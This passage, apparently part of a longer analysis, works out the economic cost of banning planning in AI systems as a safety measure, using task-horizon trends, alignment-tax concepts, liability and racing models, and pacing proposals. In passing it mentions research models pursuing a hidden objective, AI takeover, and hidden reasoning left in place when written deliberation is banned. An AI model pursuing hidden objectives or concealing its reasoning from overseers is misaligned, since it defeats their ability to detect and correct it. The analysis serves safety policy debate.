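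Outside programming, a task's length may be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found that human time predicted AI success only weakly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR found the same weak relationship for questions about videos, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If so, there is no single task length at which AI becomes useful to the economy, and an AI that can do week-long programming tasks may still fail at hour-long tasks in another job.

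Even a perfect measure of what AI can do wouldn't show how much of the paid work is in long tasks. A horizon of 16 hours means that long tasks have become possible, but customers may still mostly want short ones. Wages don't show this either, because employers usually pay for a person's time. An accountant's yearly salary could be the same whether it covers a thousand short jobs, a few long audits or a mixture of both.

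The answer also depends on whether one counts tasks, working time or income. Imagine an office that does 100 ten-minute tasks and two ten-hour tasks every week. Long tasks make up only 2% of the total but 55% of the working time. These figures don't show how much of the office's income depends on the long tasks, since a short piece of advice may be worth more than a long report.

The value of delegating a task depends on how hard it is to check the result. Suppose an agent completes 46% of three-hour tasks, and a person spends 20 minutes checking each attempt and redoes the failures. Delegating saves about an hour per task on average. A ten-minute task with an 80% success rate and a two-minute check saves six minutes, so the long task saves about ten times as much despite its lower success rate. But if checking the long task takes an hour and a half, delegating it wastes seven minutes on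 average. Tasks that can be checked quickly are also the ones where training has improved AI the most.

That gives some support to the economic premise in software, where tests can check hours of work in minutes. OpenAI's researchers are clearly willing to use agents for software work, and Udinmwen reports that computing bills for their coding agents reach $23,000 a day. But a large bill doesn't mean the tasks are long. OpenAI's staff often run several agents at once, and 20 agents working on two-hour tasks could cost as much as one agent on a 40-hour task. If most of the spending goes on tasks of an hour or two, a penalty for not planning that becomes serious only at 40 hours would affect a small part of it.

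There is little direct evidence on how wages, AI revenue or AI use are split between short and long tasks, so the premise that most value lies in long tasks is much less well supported than the trend in what AI can do. AI companies could test it by recording how long each delegated task would have taken a person, whether the agent succeeded, how long it took to check the result and what the customer paid. METR wrote in a January note that even estimating the time AI saves requires much richer data than its time horizons, such as logs from a coding tool or recordings of people's screens. Sales figures alone aren't enough, because revenue rises whether customers buy longer tasks or more short ones.

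## Would a fixed penalty stay tolerable as horizons lengthen?

Even without data on what customers pay for tasks of each length, we can work out what a given penalty would mean. Suppose a ban on some form of planning cuts AI's time horizon to one eighth of what it would otherwise be. Whether a developer could tolerate that depends on whether the factor of eight stays the same as AI improves, and on what its rivals do in the meantime.

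### A constant factor, slower growth or a ceiling

The numbers here are illustrative. If the ban always divides the horizon by the same factor *k*, the earlier formula gives a delay of *D* log<sub>2</sub> *k*, where *D* is the doubling time. An eightfold gap is three doublings, which take 21 months at METR's original doubling time of seven months and 10.8 months at the 3.6 months reported for the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. Faster progress shortens the delay, but a customer comparing restricted and unrestricted products on any given day still sees an eightfold gap. In an earlier example, doubling the error rate per step halved the horizon. That is also a constant factor, and it would put restricted systems one doubling behind, or 3.6 months at the faster rate.

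A ban might instead make AI improve more slowly. If both kinds of system start with the same horizon, and the unrestricted horizon doubles every *D<sub>u</sub>* months and the restricted one every *D<sub>r</sub>* months, the ratio between them after *t* months is

$$\frac{h_{\text{unrestricted}}}{h_{\text{restricted}}} = 2^{\,t\left(\frac{1}{D_u} - \frac{1}{D_r}\right)}$$

If the horizons of unrestricted systems double every 3.6 months and those of restricted systems every seven, the ratio between them is about 3 after one year, 9 after two and 29 after three. The length of the delay then depends on how one measures it. After two years, restricted systems match the unrestricted systems of about 12 months earlier, but they need another 23 months to reach the current level of unrestricted systems. The two measures would agree if the ratio stayed constant. Combining Greenblatt's nine-month doubling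 time for maths without written reasoning with the 3.6 months for agents would multiply the ratio by four every year, but those two figures come from very different tasks.

The restricted horizon might also stop growing, for example at 16 hours, because longer projects depend on choosing early between plans, which heuristics can't do. No penalty would appear below that length, so tests on shorter tasks wouldn't reveal the limit. A year after unrestricted systems passed 16 hours, they would be at about 160 hours. Measured from when they passed 16 hours, the delay would grow by a month every month, and restricted systems would never catch up.

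A fixed penalty can turn into slower growth if developers use their own models for research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which implies that AI speeds up the company's progress about 1.7-fold. If a developer restricted its research models and lost all of that help, a doubling time of 3.6 months would lengthen to about six, and the gap to its rivals would grow about 2.6-fold each year. The real effect would probably be smaller, since restricted models could still do many short research tasks. The developer could avoid the slowdown by exempting its research models from the ban, but those models may have access to the company's own code and training runs, where a hidden objective would be especially dangerous.

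A lag in research models doesn't have to grow without limit, though. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In their simulation, making companies wait 60 days before using each new AI model for research delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect was small because researchers kept using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. An eightfold penalty would be more like a permanent wait of 10.8 months, so the available AI models would be much worse.

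### When the loss would arrive

To translate a gap in horizons into value, suppose that a system can do every task up to its horizon and none beyond it, and that paid tasks last between one minute and 1,000 hours, a range of about 15.9 doublings. If each doubling contains the same amount of value, a system whose horizon is three doublings shorter than another's loses 3/15.9, or 19%, of the total value. The loss stays at 19% while both horizons are inside the range and falls to zero once both have passed the top.

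The result changes if the value isn't spread evenly. In the "mostly short" column below, each doubling of task length contains 20% less value than the one before. In the "mostly long" column, it contains 50% more. The figures show the share of all value that restricted systems forfeit when *k* is 8:

| Unrestricted horizon | Restricted horizon | Mostly short | Even | Mostly long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
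| 1 hour | 7.5 minutes | 26% | 19% | 1% |
| 16 hours | 2 hours | 11% | 19% | 6% |
| 200 hours | 25 hours | 5% | 19% | 27% |
| 1,000 hours | 125 hours | 3% | 19% | 70% |
| 8,000 hours | 1,000 hours | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If most of the value is in long tasks, a penalty that stays constant as a ratio looks negligible at first, then becomes enormous, and then disappears. Someone who looked at only the first three rows might conclude that the ban was harming the model's abilities more and more, when the model had only moved into more valuable work.

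Over the whole period, the loss is the same in every column. A constant factor delays progress by 10.8 months, so society loses 10.8 months of the full value. The distribution of that value only determines when the loss occurs. If developers imposed the ban when the unrestricted horizon was 16 hours, the loss still to come would be 1.4 months of full value in the "mostly short" column, 5.1 months in the "even" column and 10.3 months in the "mostly long" column.

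With slower growth, the loss also ends eventually. Starting from 16 hours, a system whose horizon doubles every 3.6 months reaches 1,000 hours after about 21 months, and one whose horizon doubles every seven months takes about 42. A ceiling of 16 hours is far worse because the loss is permanent. Restricted systems would lose 8% of the value if most of it is in short tasks, 38% if it is spread evenly, and 91% if most of it is in long tasks.

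All of this assumes that tasks longer than 1,000 hours have no value. If customers also want AI to run businesses for years, even a constant factor leaves some tasks out of reach for longer. Prices might also change. Once several companies can do short tasks, competition will push the price of those tasks towards the cost of running the model, while the only company that can do month-long projects can charge much more. Revenue could then shift to long tasks even if short ones remain just as useful to customers. Since a tenfold increase in length doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty, *k* may not stay constant even if the underlying gap in ability does.

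### How large a cost can a safety method have?

A society that had agreed on a ban might accept a delay of 10.8 months, but a single company has to worry about whether its customers will wait. Researchers discuss this problem as the "alignment tax", which the EA Forum's *alignment tax* page defines as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned. The page credits Paul Christiano with distinguishing between finding ways to pay the tax, for example by coordinating, and trying to reduce it.

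Christiano wants the penalty for using a safe method to be negligible. In *Scalable AI control*, he calls a safety method scalable if it keeps working as AI becomes more capable, without needing new insights or large amounts of extra work. A method that made future systems 1% harder to deploy would be acceptable, and so would one that needed a constant amount of work for each new problem. His example of a method that doesn't scale is training a car to copy human drivers. People take hundreds of milliseconds to react to brake lights, even when they expect them, so a perfect copy would add the same unnecessary delay. As AI improves, this car falls further behind one that works out its own way of driving.

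*Desiderata for AI alignment* also requires safe systems to be competitive, meaning that the share of resources spent on safety should shrink towards zero as AI becomes more powerful. A ceiling like the imitating car's clearly fails this standard, and so does slower growth. A constant factor is harder to classify because the penalty neither grows nor shrinks. It would pass only if developers could make up for it with a falling share of their resources.

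Christiano also considers methods that forbid a particular technique, as a ban on planning does. He thinks it is easy to see that such methods aren't competitive in general but very hard to know how far they fall short, so people can easily persuade themselves that the penalty will be acceptable. The value example shows this difficulty, since the loss from the same factor of eight ranges from 1% to 70% in the "mostly long" column alone.

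His standard isn't the only reasonable one. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* doesn't require safe systems to keep up with those built by extremely incautious developers. People could also choose to give up some benefits for safety, or get those benefits without building superintelligent agents. By this standard, a restricted system with a large penalty could still be worth having, but somebody would have to stop the incautious developers by other means.

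Christiano agrees that society will be able and willing to accept some penalty in exchange for alignment. But he worries that a larger penalty makes coordination harder, and that without coordination, whoever takes the most risk will build the most efficient systems.

### Performance, development and waiting

Jan Leike, who then led a safety team at OpenAI, described three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is a drop in the finished model's performance at something. A development tax is the money and effort spent on aligning the model. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to align a trained model well enough to release it.

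Leike suggests measuring the performance tax by how much extra computation the aligned model needs at run time to match the unaligned one. If it always has to produce two answers and pick the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%, since the other nine tenths need no extra computation. Leike's post gives this figure as 40%, and a reader pointed out the error.

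This measure can be calculated for voting, one of the ways around a ban that takes the least extra computation. With MAKER's voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a tenfold higher error rate required 4.1 calls per step instead of 3.0, a performance tax of 37%. This is close to a best case, because the puzzle split neatly into single moves. On tasks that nobody can split, extra computation may never be enough, in which case the measure can't give a figure.

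Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers whose software calls a model over the internet can easily switch to another one. He mentions OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Those competitors became more widely used, though he notes that the products also differed in other ways.

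Alignment can also make a product more attractive. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to follow instructions. People preferred its answers to the original model's even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and the original had 175 billion. Customers will accept a less capable network if it is more useful to them. But every user could notice that InstructGPT followed instructions better, and it is not obvious what similar benefit a network that can't plan would offer.

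The tax matters less when a system has no competitors. Leike's example is AI that does alignment research. If this research normally costs 1% of the budget for a new model, a tax of 1,000% raises it to only 11%. He thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable there, as long as it doesn't compound from one generation to the next. A company could therefore use restricted models for some internal work long before they were competitive enough to sell. Time would still matter, because safety research that takes too long can't keep up with new models.

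### Can reliability or liability pay for the difference?

Buyers have their own reasons to want safe systems. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. A travel agency, for example, might use the model to answer customers, and suffer if the model gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. Such accidents add to each firm's costs, and they become rarer as the firm or the provider spends more on safety training.

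In this model, competition makes the firms spend more on safety. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so firms generally invest more than would be best for the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates don't fully reward it for the accidents it prevents.

The same reasoning can favour a restricted system that costs more to run. Suppose an unrestricted agent charges $100 per project and has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $50,000 of damage to the buyer, for an expected total of $150. A restricted agent charges $137 to cover the extra calls but has only a one-in-10,000 chance of causing the same damage, for an expected total of $142. A buyer who bears the damage and knows the probabilities should choose the restricted agent, even though it charges 37% more.

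A ban on planning probably would not bring this advantage. The accidents in Tsoy's model are everyday errors that buyers can see and that more training data can reduce, and he explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The ban is meant to prevent a network from pursuing a hidden objective, which might cause a disaster before it ever showed up in a buyer's records. In everyday work, a restricted agent might even be less reliable, because planning can help an agent avoid mistakes and recover from them.

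Many of the victims wouldn't be customers either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a market failure, in which developers don't pay for the harm their products do to others. Liability could correct some of this by making developers or buyers pay. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability, along with coordination and the benefits of reliable systems, among the reasons competition doesn't always reduce safety. But liability works best for harms that courts can trace and companies can afford. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it many times over, so it has too little reason to prevent one. Tsoy also finds that strict safety rules reduce profits and may drive a provider out of the market.

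### What racing does to restraint

Competition between the companies that build the most advanced models may be harsher than competition for ordinary customers, because being first could be worth so much. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three such companies. Each chooses how much of its computing power to use to make AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but this research raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy what all three have at stake. Each company counts only its own share of that loss.

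The racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow down only partly, so it gives up much of its chance at the prize for a small part of the safety benefit.

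Gan's model can't establish how strong the actual race is, because Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies spend half of their computing power on research. The model does show why a penalty's absolute size may matter less than who bears it. A ban on all three companies would leave none of them at a disadvantage, even if it made every company's AI much worse, whereas a far smaller penalty on only one company could make that company lose the prize.

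Many companies can also hardly afford to slow down. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments last for years and depend on rapid progress, so a company that accepted a long delay might struggle to pay for them.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. They chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. AI companies may not behave like volunteers in a simple game, but if they do, a ban on planning would be hardest to maintain while the developers following it are falling further behind. A developer might get used to a penalty that stays a constant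 factor, but if the ban slowed growth or imposed a ceiling, the temptation to lift it would increase every year.

### How long a lag would developers accept?

Developers have accepted delays before. Leike reports that OpenAI took about nine months to align GPT-3 but could later produce a fairly good aligned model within three months, partly because it could reuse data and code. Nine months is close to the 10.8-month delay in the example, but it was a one-time delay for an early product and would not recur with every later model.

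The delays companies now offer voluntarily are much shorter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He thought coordination would let companies take this time without losing their commercial advantage. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. Anthropic committed to only 14 days, as an experiment. Häggström called this wholly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

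Governments might accept more delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If the leader stopped completely, the rival would need about a year to catch up, so the leader's regulator could accept about a year of delay.

These lags can be converted into the largest constant factor that would fit within them, *k* = 2<sup>lag/*D*</sup>:

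| Lag | Source of the figure | Largest *k* if horizons double every 3.6 months | Largest *k* if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic's commitment | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 60 to 90 days | Amodei's proposal | 1.5 to 1.8 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| 4 to 8 months | Lead over the closest rival country | 2.2 to 4.7 | 1.5 to 2.2 |
| 12 months | Delay that a regulator could afford | 10 | 3.3 |

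An eightfold penalty fits only in the last row, and only if progress is fast. A twofold penalty would fit within the leading country's advantage at the faster pace. Neither comes close to fitting within the 14 days Anthropic has volunteered, which apply only to research on more capable models. The company can sell a new model immediately, so the commitment is little evidence of how long it would let customers go without one.

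A growing penalty would eventually use up the lead, even if the penalty started small. If the restricted leader's task horizon doubled every seven months and its rival's every 3.6, a rival that started four to eight months behind would overtake it after about 8 to 16 months. If the leader hit a ceiling and stopped improving, the rival would catch up in four to eight months. Both estimates assume that the rival would keep improving at the same pace without the leader's help. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have less capable models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal.

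Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15% cap on the computing power companies spend on making AI more capable would gain about a year if it began in January 2027, but they think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. Such an agreement could also make a large penalty from banning planning tolerable, since every participant would bear it.

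But participants would need to check that the others were complying. Auditors can measure how much computing power a company uses for research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) but warn that companies could manipulate the measure. A ban on internal search would be much harder to enforce, because researchers don't agree on what counts as search and have no general test for it. A company that secretly kept the ability would gain the whole advantage the others had given up, which would be largest if the penalty grew with time. A ban on written deliberation would be easier to check, but it would remove the reasoning that people can read and leave the hidden kind in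 place.
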